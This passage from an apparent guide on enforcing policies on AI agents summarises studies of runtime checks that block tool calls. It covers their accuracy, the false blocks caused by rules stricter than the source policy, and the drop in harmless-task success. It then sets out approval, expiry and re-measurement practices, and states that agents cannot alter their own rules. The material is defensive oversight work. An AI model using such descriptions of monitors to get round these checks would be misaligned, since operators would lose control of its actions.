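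Reddy and colleagues also audited each check separately by testing whether the reference solution contained the blocked action. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42, a difference that a combined figure would have hidden. They conclude that the cancellation check produced nearly all of the gain, but removing it from a set of five lowered success by only two percentage points, so its exact contribution is unclear. They wrote the checks for the same tasks they used for testing, and the explanations sent to the agent may account for some of the improvement.

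In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of enforcement on task completion depends on what the agent can do after a block. On τ²-Bench, five models completed 72.7% of tasks without enforcement, 68.9% when a blocked agent learned only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also learned which rule it had broken. The 70.9% rate isn't significantly different from the rate without enforcement. On another benchmark, where the agent could read data but had no way to obtain permission to change it, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

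Two of Sankar and colleagues' rules were stricter than the airline and retail policies they came from, and those two alone stopped 164 of the 1,702 calls that the system blocked on τ²-Bench. If the benchmark's policy is the requirement, up to a tenth of the blocked calls were false violations caused by the wording of these two rules, so they are an obvious place to start a repair.

### Approval, expiry and measuring again

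The person whose work a rule interrupts is well placed to report a problem but shouldn't approve the repair alone, because loosening the rule makes their own work easier. The rule owner should decide whether the new rule still meets the requirement, and someone else should confirm the test results. The agent should not be able to change the rule or the list of actions the rule covers. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, an engineer owns that list. Their design also distinguishes access from authority. For example, a junior insurance underwriter can press the approve button on a policy that needs a senior colleague's approval because of its value.

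Exceptions need an end date, and an approval may need to lapse earlier if the facts behind it change. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent approves an insurance claim at $4,800 under a rule that requires senior review from $5,000. Before payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so their system cancels the permission to pay and sends the claim for review. If the estimate later returns to $4,800, the system makes a new decision instead of restoring the old permission. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the other. Because the designers wrote the cases, the result shows that the system follows its specification but doesn't measure how often approvals go out of date in practice.

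The record of the shop's exception during an email outage should name the requirement, the person who approved the exception, the condition (the email system is down) and an expiry date. The exception should end when the email system recovers or on the expiry date, whichever comes first. Permission for a single action can be narrower still. Sankar and colleagues tie each customer confirmation to one exact action and the current state of the data, and let the agent use it only once.

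The shop should measure the rates again whenever something they depend on changes:

- **The agent's model.** Stored runs show how the old model behaved, so the shop needs a sample of new ones. When Reddy and colleagues used the same four checks with GPT-5.2, success fell on three tasks where a check fired, despite the overall gain.
- **The model that applies the rules.** Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 raised Permission Assistant's leakage from 8.1% to 12.9% and lowered its sufficiency from 96% to 82%.
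- **A tool.** A new name, argument or error message can break the mapping from records to activities, so the shop should replay known runs before it trusts any new flags.
- **The policy.** A new requirement can turn a legitimate run into a breach or the reverse, so reviewers have to relabel the stored runs before anyone replays a rule on them.

Operators can also loosen their settings without any formal change. Reviewing a small random sample of flagged, unflagged and unchecked runs each month would catch both this and gradual changes in what customers ask for.
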